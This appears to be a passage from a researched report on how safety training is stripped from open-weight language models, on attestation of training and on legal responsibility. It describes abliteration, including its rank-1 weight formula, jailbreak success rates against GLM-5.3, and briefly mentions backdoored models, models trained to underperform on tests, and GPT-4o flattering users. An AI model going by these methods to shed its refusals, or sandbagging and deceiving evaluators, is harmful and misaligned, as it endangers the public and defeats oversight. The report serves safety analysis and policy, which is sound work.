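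Hardware also limits the use of modified models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that running an edited version of GLM-5.3, a very large Chinese model, at a workable speed would take enormous computing power. Small models run on a cheap laptop but can do less.

Nobody can directly observe how people use these models, because they run on users' own machines and don't need the internet. WXXI News therefore relies on anecdotes. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls was advised to remove a model's refusals. Neither case shows that a model gave useful help. The evidence of harm is stronger for images. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight models have become the most common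 tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### What the hosting platform removes

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that no longer refuses requests was not necessarily designed for any of these, so for most of the 6,500, it is unclear whether the policy forbids them.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. When Stokel-Walker checked in November, another edited GLM-5.3 by the same uploader was still available to users who accepted certain conditions, and other uploaders were still advertising models for offensive uses. Hugging Face did not answer when he asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

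Checking thousands of models by their behaviour would be expensive, and Casper and colleagues note that such platforms struggle to identify models that break their rules. Taking the models down would also do little against a determined attacker. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that this differs from making such models available to everyone.

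### Tests by a newspaper and a competitor

The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested modified models in May 2026. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a toxic gas in a crowded room, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The newspaper's journalists also removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 themselves, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. The modified model discussed subjects that the original had refused to.

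These are demonstrations rather than measurements, because the published account gives no number of requests, no rate of compliance before and after, and no expert judgement of whether the answers were correct. The account is better evidence of how much effort removal takes. In 2023 Yang and colleagues needed about an hour on a graphics processor and a set of harmful examples, while by 2026 a journalist could get a similar result without either. The program's developer told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

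Google replied that abliteration is a known problem for all open models, and that its own models go through rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses its open models' capabilities before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Neither Google nor the person close to Meta said whether the tests cover copies with their refusals removed.

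Anthropic, which sells closed models, published a more systematic test in September 2026. It tested GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had released in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, and that these attacks failed against Claude, Anthropic's own model, with its safeguards in place.

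According to Tom's Hardware, the unmodified GLM-5.3 refused plain harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. Two attacks that did not change its weights succeeded 64 and 92 per cent of the time. Editing the weights cut refusals to 6 per cent, and to 14 per cent for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, adds that the edited model still performed most of its normal tasks.

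Attacks that changed no weights also succeeded. GLM-5.3's ordinary refusal rate looked as good as a competitor's, but it was a poor guide to how even the model Zhipu released would behave under attack. Changing the weights further weakened a safeguard that was already weak.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion that open models are less safe than closed ones, and outsiders cannot try the weight edit on Claude. Still, the result on refusals is close to what researchers have found on many smaller models. Fasano and colleagues edited the model's weights instead of fine-tuning it, so their test adds no evidence about how many training examples it would take to remove refusals from a model of this size.

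The test does add evidence about what a model can do without its refusals. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users because of its hacking ability, succeeded 56 times. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues judged that models stripped of safety training posed limited risk because the models' abilities were limited. This result weakens that reassurance for cybersecurity.

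### Publicly available fine-tunes of small models

Most people who publish a fine-tuned model are not trying to remove its refusals. An organisation may adopt such a model for coding or customer service without knowing how its maker trained it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) measured how far some of these models had moved from their originals.

Han and Takahashi began with four popular open-weight models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and found about 2,700 derivatives of them on Hugging Face. A keyword filter reduced these to about 1,300. A language model then scored each remaining model's description by whether it named the task, the training method, the dataset and any safety information. Han and Takahashi read the highest-scoring descriptions and chose a varied set of models, including some deliberately unsafe ones. The main study covers 14 models from two families,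 Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, including the originals.

The 14 models are therefore not a random sample. People who document their work well may also train more carefully, which would make the sample look safer than the average upload. Choosing unsafe models on purpose has the opposite effect. The study doesn't show which effect is larger, so its averages can't be used as estimates for the other 2,700 or so models.

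Each model answered requests from 15 public tests, and three language models judged the answers by majority vote. For tests of harmful requests, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − share of harmful requests that succeed)

so a higher score is safer. Other tests measured help with cyberattacks, needless refusal of harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the points that each model or group lost compared with the developer's safety-trained original. A minus sign means that it did better.

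| Model or group | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama family, average of 8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Llama, pretrained only | 17.5 | 34.5 | −3.5 | 13.5 |
| Llama, labelled as abliterated | 1.9 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen family, average of 4 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen, trained for function calling | −18.5 | −8.2 | 29.7 | 0.6 |

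The Llama family lost 4.9 points of safety on average, but that figure includes the pretrained model, which is not a fine-tune of the finished one. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. One other model lost 14.2 points, and the remaining six lost 1.3 on average.

The Qwen average is misleading in a similar way. One model became 18.5 points safer on harmful requests but lost nearly 30 points for refusing harmless ones. The other three lost 5.2 points of safety on average, mostly because one coding model lost 13.5.

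The model labelled as abliterated is the clearest reason not to trust labels. It scored less than 2 points below the original on harmful requests and was slightly more likely to refuse harmless ones. The test could have shown a larger drop, since the pretrained model lost 17.5 points on it. The edit may have worked badly on such a small model, or the uploader may have described it wrongly. A count of tagged models therefore includes some that still refuse and misses untagged ones that have stopped.

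Han and Takahashi also compared each model's refusal direction with the original's. In the Llama family, the cosine between the two ranged from 1.00 down to 0.18, an angle of about 80 degrees. But how far the direction had turned was only weakly related to how much worse a model scored across the four kinds of test, and some models whose directions had barely changed scored much worse. Checking the weights this way therefore can't replace testing a model's answers.

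Han and Takahashi then tried a repair that organisations could apply to a downloaded model without training it. They computed a safety direction once from the original model and strengthened it in the weights of every derivative, an approach close to SPECTRA's. For the Llama models, this raised the score on harmful requests by about 8.5 points on average, more than the models had lost, with little effect on ordinary abilities. In the Qwen family, the gains in safety came with a larger rise in needless refusals and a larger loss of general ability. The repair is meant for organisations that serve the model to others, and Han and Takahashi do not claim that it resists someone who can change the weights.

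### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI removed the refusals from a near-final copy of the larger of its two versions and measured that copy's dangerous abilities directly. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They argue that developers should study a model modified in this way, rather than report only how often the released model refuses.

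They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, a computing budget of millions of dollars and the ability to collect data on a dangerous subject, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to imitate this attacker.

Wallace and colleagues first trained the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0 per cent, while the model kept its ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology they trained it on specialist questions while it used a web browser, and for cybersecurity on 264 hacking challenges of the kind used in student competitions.

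The biology results show that a released model's score can be misleading. On a set of long questions about making biological threats, gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused them all, while experts score about 20 per cent. After fine-tuning, the model scored above the experts, but it remained below them at finding errors in laboratory procedures, a task closer to practical work.

Wallace and colleagues compared the trained gpt-oss with a version of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, that did not refuse requests. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. On OpenAI's internal tests, another open-weight model usually scored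 at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

Training barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance. The original model had never refused those tests, so removing refusals did not help. After training, its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

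OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* concludes that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology with open models, but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The paper states that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

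Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training. Those models would probably have scored higher with it, which would have narrowed the gap between them and gpt-oss and supports the claim that the release added little. However, the researchers may not have reached the worst case for gpt-oss either, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try putting back the dangerous material that OpenAI had kept out of pretraining. Some scores are uncertain by several points, which is as large as some of the differences between models. OpenAI was also testing its own product, although anyone with similar resources can now repeat the work on the published weights.

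Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with comparing each release only with what is already available. If every new open model scores 3 points above the best earlier one, each release looks like a small step, but after ten of them the best open model is 30 points better. They therefore recommend considering a model's absolute level of risk as well as the risk it adds.

OpenAI filtered harmful biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets that it had not halved for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. After the same training not to refuse, the two models scored about equally well on biology, so the halving appears to have had little effect. O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more strictly, so their success does not conflict with OpenAI's result.

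### What other developers have reported

Casper and colleagues looked for similar tests by other developers. In October 2025 they identified the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a language model that year, and read the documentation for each one's most downloaded model family. These families included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported how its model behaved after deliberate tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had published adversarial fine-tuning tests run before release.

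None of the ten mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages to watch for misuse. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some of them in a few sentences at most.

The survey covers only what developers published, and Casper and colleagues stress that a developer that reported no tests may still have run some. It may have kept the results private, perhaps because they were discouraging or would help attackers. The finding also dates from October 2025, and the models released in 2026 are more capable. An unpublished test is of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because it gives them no figure for how a modified copy behaves.

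### The case for open weights

Casper and colleagues want better safeguards for open-weight models, but they also argue for releasing them. Open weights let people adapt AI to their own needs, spread access to it and allow research that developers of closed models might not permit or do themselves. They cite DeepSeek-R1, whose release let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the best of its time. They also warn that some models could concentrate great power if their developers kept them closed. Much of the evidence on how fine-tuning removes refusals exists only because Meta, Alibaba and others published weights that researchers could train and inspect. Such research will depend even more on published weights as OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service.

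Models without refusals also have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, told NPR that they help in catching criminals and in cybersecurity research, and an NCITE scientist said that police may use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of the editing program objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask, and says that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, their advantage would become permanent.

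These arguments are strongest for models whose worst uses would do limited harm. The main counterargument is that a release can't be undone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, whose larger version had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Whether this matters in practice depends on how much more help a modified model gives than people can already get elsewhere, which Casper and colleagues consider unclear.

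Keeping a capable model closed may delay the spread of its abilities more than prevent it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, which has a similar ability to write exploits, was available for download about four months later. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders, but judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do.

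## What an attestation of safety training proves after the model changes hands

If Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 with a cryptographic proof that the model had gone through safety training, the proof would still have been valid after Anthropic's weight edit removed most of the model's refusals. It would have applied to the file Zhipu published, not to Anthropic's edited copy.

Such a proof supports a process claim, a claim about how someone made a model, such as "The developer trained this model on 100,000 safety samples." A property claim is about how a model behaves, such as "This model gave the worst-rated answer to 1 of 330 harmful requests." People who ask for evidence of safety training mostly want to know how the copy they are dealing with behaves.

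### How secure hardware proves that training took place

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 256-bit fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

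A digital signature lets anyone with the public key check that the holder of the matching secret key signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since. But if a developer signs a statement about its own training run, the signature shows only that the developer made the statement.

Secure hardware can supply better evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that isolates a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, used Intel's version to produce a proof of training:

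1. The processor loads the training program into the protected area and computes the program's fingerprint.
2. The program computes the fingerprint of the training data as it reads them.
3. The program trains the model and computes the fingerprint of the finished weights.
4. The hardware signs the fingerprints of the model, its architecture and its data together, along with that of the program. The chip's manufacturer certifies the signing key.
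5. A verifier checks the signature and compares the program's fingerprint with that of a training program that someone they trust has examined.

One signature covers all the fingerprints, so a developer cannot take the proof from a carefully trained model and attach it to another. The verifier doesn't need to see the weights or the data. But a dataset's fingerprint does not reveal what is in it, so someone has to vouch that the dataset contains safety examples. The system, called Laminator, relies on certificates from outside bodies that the verifier trusts.

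Duddu and colleagues tested six small models with about 12,000 to 14.7 million parameters. Computing and signing the fingerprints added at most 0.32 per cent to the training time. Training itself was slow because it ran on an ordinary processor, and a text classifier with 2 million parameters took 59 hours.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended the method to language models. They combined Intel processors that isolate a whole virtual machine with NVIDIA graphics processors that have a secure mode. Large datasets are a difficulty because they may not fit in protected memory. The program then reads records in random order from an ordinary disk, and the machine's owner could swap a record after the system had checked it. The system therefore fingerprints each record d when the program uses it, together with the record's number, and multiplies the results:

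H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n), modulo a large prime

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so random sampling doesn't affect H. Hashing each record with its number exposes any attempt to put one record in another's place.

The system also covers changes to a finished model, including fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save space) and pruning (removing some of the weights). The hardware signs the fingerprints of the model before and after the change, the settings, the type of change and any dataset used. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA on about 52,000 instruction examples, and the proof added at most 2.3 per cent to the time taken. It added 4.8 per cent when they quantized Llama-3.1-8B. The only model they trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

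Neither team tested preference training, which supplied much of Llama 2-Chat's safety training. Both teams rely on the chip manufacturers' keys staying secret. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the hardware, such as tapping the connection to memory, which is a serious omission if the developer whose claim is in doubt also owns the data centre.

### Checking a training record without secure hardware

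Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a proof of training data that a verifier can test without trusting any chip. The developer hands over a transcript containing the training data, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier needs tests that take less.

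Their main test uses the fact that a model briefly remembers text it has just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure

memorisation = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

This figure should jump between the checkpoints before and after the model trained on d. If a developer invents a checkpoint, the jump is missing.

The same measure can expose a developer who claims more training than took place, which is a temptation with safety data. The verifier finds the jump size below which a tenth of held-out examples fall. If 4 per cent of the claimed training examples also fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40 per cent, of the claimed data. In tests on GPT-2, this estimate distinguished honestly reported segments of the run from segments in which the developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data.

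Choi and colleagues also make the developer derive the order of the training data from a fingerprint of the dataset, so changing one bit of one example would completely change the order. This stops a cheating developer from working backwards from the final weights to build an innocent-looking dataset that leads to them.

These tests use 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original run when they sample 1 per cent of the data. Checking suspicious segments takes more computing, because the verifier retrains from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the developer's.

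This method is poorly suited to safety training. It does not cover reinforcement learning, which Llama 2-Chat's preference stage used, because the data do not exist in advance. It also misses modest amounts of undisclosed data added to a few segments. The GPT-2 run saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, while the ten-example attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat took five steps. A developer could probably hide an attack of that length between two checkpoints, unless its larger steps moved the weights suspiciously far. The verifier also needs access to the developer's data and weights, and hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

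Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, likewise criticise memorisation tests as poor at detecting added data. Their system records every weight update in a signed chain and replays a random sample of the updates. It also multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix and stores a fingerprint of the much smaller result. To keep that result unchanged, a cheater has to alter many weights at once, which makes the change easier to catch in a replay. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times the memory.

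Random replay is weakest against short attacks. If a verifier replays a share p of all steps, and no other check exposes the k false ones, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If, for illustration, the system replays 1 per cent of steps, it has a 99 per cent chance of catching 500 false steps but only a 5 per cent chance of catching five. Replaying half of all steps raises the chance of catching five to 97 per cent but takes much more computation. The practical version of the system also relies on what Liu and Sharma call an engineering assumption, that the developer cannot take apart or imitate a disguised program that runs alongside the training.

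### From the training process to the model's behaviour

When attestation methods work, they prove that a file with a given fingerprint came out of a given training process, but not that the model refuses harmful requests.

Inferring a model's behaviour from its training process has some support, since the models that Hsiung and colleagues built with safety examples gave far fewer harmful answers than those built without them. But the same process does not always produce the same behaviour. Fraser and colleagues' five copies of a model differed only in their random seed, and each could have carried an equally valid proof of training, yet their safety scores differed.

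Inspecting the certified data doesn't settle whether fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals. GPT-4 and the moderation tools flagged nothing in Qi and colleagues' ten obedience examples, so an honest certifier might well have approved them. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a cleaned version of Alpaca in their demonstration. Fine-tuning on the original Alpaca had raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent, but they timed the proofs and did not measure refusals. A proof that the fine-tuning took place as described would be valid whether or not it had weakened the model's refusals.

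Duddu and colleagues accept this limit, writing that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". In their example, an attestation can confirm that the developer used differential privacy, a training method meant to protect the people whose data a model learns from, but not that the developer implemented it correctly.

Even people who want to build verification into AI chips have the same doubt. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could sign claims about how the chip is used or enforce rules. In an appendix on what such chips could verify, they concede that just establishing whether a developer used reinforcement learning "may not be very useful". They hope future research will show how safety depends on particular training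 methods, which would make such proofs more informative. They also doubt that a chip could automatically check whether a model is "safe", because it may be impossible to state the claim precisely enough.

### From the released file to its descendants

Even if proof of a model's training perfectly established its behaviour, it would cover only the file whose fingerprint was signed. Fine-tuning the released weights θ produces new weights θ′ with a different fingerprint, h(θ′), so the proof remains true of θ but does not apply to θ′.

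The effect on the models people use can be large even if few of them are modified copies. Suppose that a share q of the copies in use have lost their refusals, that r₀ is the harmfulness rate of the original and r₁ that of a modified copy. If every copy receives the same harmful requests, the average rate is

(1 − q) × r₀ + q × r₁

As an illustration, take Qi and colleagues' rates for Llama-2-7b-Chat, 0.3 per cent before harmful fine-tuning and 80 per cent after it, and suppose that 1 per cent of copies are modified:

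0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 80% ≈ 1.1%

The average rate has more than tripled, and the 1 per cent of copies that were modified produce nearly three-quarters of the worst-rated answers. Modifying fewer than four copies in every thousand would double the original rate. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of modified copies, and for copies that refuse less often after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

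| Share of copies modified (illustrative) | Average rate if harmful fine-tuning modified them | Average rate if Alpaca fine-tuning modified them | Is the proof about the original still valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | Yes |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% | Yes |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.5% | Yes |
| 10% | 8.3% | 1.9% | Yes |

Nobody knows what share of any open-weight model's copies have been modified. Assuming that every copy receives the same requests probably makes the average too low, because people who want harmful answers will seek out copies that give them. If modified copies make up 1 per cent of the total but each receives ten times as many harmful requests as an unmodified one, the average rises to 7.6 per cent. Someone dealing with one particular copy faces a rate of either 0.3 or 80 per cent, not the average.

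### Who can check the fingerprint, and who wants to

A fingerprint can distinguish the two kinds of copy if someone computes it and has a reason to report the result honestly. Whether anyone does depends on the kind of access.

| Access | Who can compute the running model's fingerprint | Who has a reason to want it checked | What a different fingerprint reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The provider | Users, and businesses that build on the service | The provider has changed or replaced the model |
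| Hosted fine-tuning | The provider | The customer, and people who use the customer's product | Very little, since every customer's copy differs |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Deployers who want the original, and people who use their products | Someone has changed the file, for an unknown reason |

Users who can only send prompts can't inspect the weights, so they depend on what the provider is willing to prove. *AEX* (2026) describes signatures on the requests and responses that pass through a service, which can expose a middleman who alters them. These signatures don't prove which weights produced an answer, and if the signer is dishonest, they prove only that it signed the messages. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, secure hardware signs the fingerprints of the model, question and response together, so a user could compare the model's fingerprint with that of the version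 the provider had tested. The signing added 4 to 11 per cent to the running time in a test session of 50 prompts. Providers have some reason to offer such proof because it would help them win customers who worry about receiving a cheaper model than the one they pay for. But each update changes the model's fingerprint, so the provider would have to repeat the tests and publish the results each time.

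The available proofs for hosted fine-tuning mostly protect the customer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that lets customers confirm, without seeing the weights, that the provider used the agreed data, base model and settings, and that the answers come from the resulting model. If a customer uploads harmful examples, the proof will still be valid, since the provider did train on them. Outsiders, who need protection in that case, depend on the provider's own screening and tests.

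When a model's weights are open, anyone who runs a copy can easily fingerprint it. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests, the measurements for a single answer, which included fingerprinting a 15-gigabyte model, took about 27 seconds. But someone who has stripped out the refusals already knows the fingerprint won't match the attested model's, and has no reason to publish it. People who use a product built on the copy have a reason to check it, but they can't see the file. When someone runs a model on their own computer for their own use, nobody else is involved who could ask for proof.

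*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing models while they run and treats local use of open weights as a gap in their coverage. Fine-tuning removes the enforcement measures inside the model, although controls on the platform that hosts it can persist. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs a model itself.

When someone does check an open-weight copy, a changed fingerprint is weak evidence that its safety training has been removed. The fingerprint also changes when someone compresses the weights, saves them in another format or fine-tunes them to summarise documents. Most of the Llama derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested had lost little safety, so treating every changed fingerprint as a sign of removed refusals would produce many false alarms.

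*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports a further test that might distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. It scores a model's internal activity on 16 contrasting pairs of prompts. Among 14 models, it flagged two versions of Dolphin that complied with 82 and 95 per cent of test requests. It also flagged Mistral-7B-Instruct, an official release, which complied with 95 per cent. But an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 passed with a high score even though it complied with 97 per cent, so asking it harmful questions would have caught what the test missed. The paper calls the signal moderate. One possible reason for the miss is that a fine-tuned model can still represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones after it has stopped refusing them, as Zhang and colleagues found.

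### Confirming that a deployer runs the original

The easiest use of an attestation is to let honest deployers confirm that they have the file the developer tested. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate in front of an organisation's own systems. Developers sign claims about a model's data, training code and safety checks, and tie them to the fingerprint of the exact file. The gate checks the signatures, scans the file and then admits it, blocks it or quarantines it until someone supplies the missing evidence. This would stop a modified copy from passing as the original. The paper sets out a position and a plan for testing it, but has no results yet.

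In the illustration, suppose that half of the modified copies, which make up 1 per cent of all copies, belong to people who don't know about the change. If these people all checked their copies and switched to the original, the average harmfulness rate would fall from 1.1 to 0.7 per cent. The other half would remain in use because their owners want the modified version.

Even a check done honestly can miss a change if it covers only the main file, because a LoRA addition can sit in a separate file and leave the main file's fingerprint unchanged. *TamperBench* includes an attack that changes a model's internal activity while the model runs, without changing its weights. A useful check therefore has to cover every file that affects the answers and the program that runs the model.

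Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out bad behaviour that was in the model all along, such as a backdoor. The check also doesn't help deployers who fine-tune the model for their own work, since their copies never match the original.

### A chain of changes with a test after each

Those deployers could attest each change instead. In a system like Chantasantitam and colleagues', one proof would link the developer's release A to a fine-tuned model B, and another would link B to a compressed version C. A verifier who received an answer signed with C's fingerprint could then trace the model back to A. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar link that needs no secure hardware, a proof that a new model stays within a declared limit of change from a committed original.

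The links establish where C came from, but B or C may have lost its refusals, so the chain needs a new safety test after each change. Tools for signing the test results exist. *LAMINATOR* describes how secure hardware can sign a model's fingerprint, a test dataset's fingerprint and the resulting score together. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to safety benchmarks, with a public registry for the signed results, and demonstrates it on Llama-3.1.

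Scores depend heavily on how the tester measures refusal, so the signature on a score should cover the judge, the sampling settings and the number of attempts as well as the requests. A hosted judge such as GPT-4 would be hard to include, because its provider can change it and outsiders cannot fingerprint it. An open-weight judge would be easier to include.

Whoever makes the change can also choose which result to submit. Suppose that random variation between training runs gives each copy a 30 per cent chance of passing. Someone who trains five copies has a

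1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

chance that at least one will pass, and can attest that one alone. A registry would expose this only if it also recorded the failures. Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. Qi and colleagues' model with the secret words could have earned a good signed score. Petrie and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem to make tests reliable when someone has trained a model to underperform on them.

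The limits of change that *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* proposes are no substitute for a test, because small changes are enough to remove refusals. To delete the refusal direction r, a vector of length 1, from a weight matrix W, abliteration computes

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

The change that abliteration makes, r rᵀ W, has rank 1, so a rule that allows changes of up to rank 8, an ordinary size for LoRA, would allow it. A rule that allows any change to 5 per cent of the weights would let someone disable the 3 per cent on which safety depended in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The paper presenting the proofs says that they do not guarantee benign behaviour and that safety evaluation remains necessary.

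Once there is a sound test of C, the original attestation of safety training adds little to what a user knows about C's refusals. The chain of attestations still helps to establish which base model and data went into C. Its greatest weakness is that anyone can download the weights and edit them on an ordinary computer, producing a working model with no proof attached. The missing proof has consequences only where someone requires it.

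### Attesting the model as it runs

A bank, hospital or government department could require its supplier to prove, with each session or answer, that the model running is the one that passed the tests. This would reveal changes made after testing, because a new fine-tune would have a different fingerprint. Signing every answer in hardware can be slow for small models. Duddu and colleagues suggest creating a signing key inside the protected environment, having the hardware attest to it once, and then using the key to sign each answer.

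The supplier may own the machine, so the exclusion of physical attacks matters again. Petrie and colleagues' enclosure is meant to counter these attacks by erasing the chip's secret keys if someone tampers with it. They also describe controlled deployment, in which a model's weights leave a chip only in encrypted form and only approved chips can decrypt them. The owner of an approved chip could use the model but could not fine-tune away its safeguards. This would solve the problem of descendants for those models, but their weights could no longer be released openly.

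The enclosures would take years of work, and Petrie and colleagues expect that determined people will always find some computing power outside the system. For weights that people have already downloaded, proof of which model is running protects users whose suppliers agree to provide it, but it doesn't stop someone from running an abliterated model on a laptop.

### Attesting how well a safeguard resists tampering

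A developer could instead attest a property that concerns modified copies. It would run a set of fine-tuning attacks on the model inside secure hardware, measure the harmful answers afterwards, and sign the results with the model's fingerprint:

highest StrongREJECT score after any attack in set A, within n steps = s

This claim is only about the released file, so it remains true after someone else changes a copy. It also gives the reader some idea of what a changed copy might do, which a proof of safety training does not. It is the only reply that addresses descendants whose makers refuse to cooperate.

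The claim covers only the attacks in the set, which is a weakness because Qi, Wei and colleagues defeated published safeguards with small changes to the attacks. For refusal, an accurate certificate would currently have a high s, since every model in *TamperBench* scored high under at least one attack. A high s would still help someone deciding whether to rely on the model's refusals, because it would show that they shouldn't. It would also be more informative than most developers' documentation, which rarely mentioned tampering at the time of Casper and colleagues' survey.

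Developers could likewise sign the results of a worst-case test of dangerous abilities, like the one OpenAI ran for gpt-oss. An attacker can add knowledge through further training, so the result would still depend on how much effort the developer put into imitating an attacker.

### What the original attestation is still good for

A proof of safety training remains evidence about the developer. A regulator or customer can use it to check whether the company did the training it described, with the data it described, before release. Choi and colleagues' test for skipped data can expose a company that exaggerates its training. They add that auditors can choose better tests if they know what went into a model, including any data likely to give it particular harmful abilities.

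Users can also learn more about modified copies from some process claims than from a claim about refusal training. If a developer kept dangerous material out of pretraining, every copy starts without that material, even if its owner later removes the refusals. O'Brien and Rosati's teams disagree about how far this slows someone who sets out to teach the copy that material. Liu and Sharma's records let a verifier check that a particular document was not in the training data, if the developer opens the data to inspection. A modified copy may still have learned about the subject from other documents or from its new owner, but the check narrows down where the knowledge could have come from.

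Investigators who recover the model involved in an incident can also use the fingerprint to check within minutes whether it is the developer's release. If it matches and nothing else in the system altered its answers, the next step is to examine the developer's training and tests. If it doesn't match, someone changed the model after release, but the fingerprint alone cannot identify that person or show whether the change contributed to the harm.

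## Who answers for a modified model under the law

When someone changes a model after its release, legal responsibility for the changed copy could fall on the developer who published the weights, the person who changed them, or the website or company that offers the copy to others. The European Union has a written test for deciding who is responsible, and almost nobody who removes a model's refusals would meet it.

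### The European Union's one-third test

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places most duties on a model's provider. For a general-purpose model, which can do a wide range of tasks, the provider is whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Providers generally have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model carries what the Act calls systemic risk, they must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic steps, counted as floating-point operations (FLOP).

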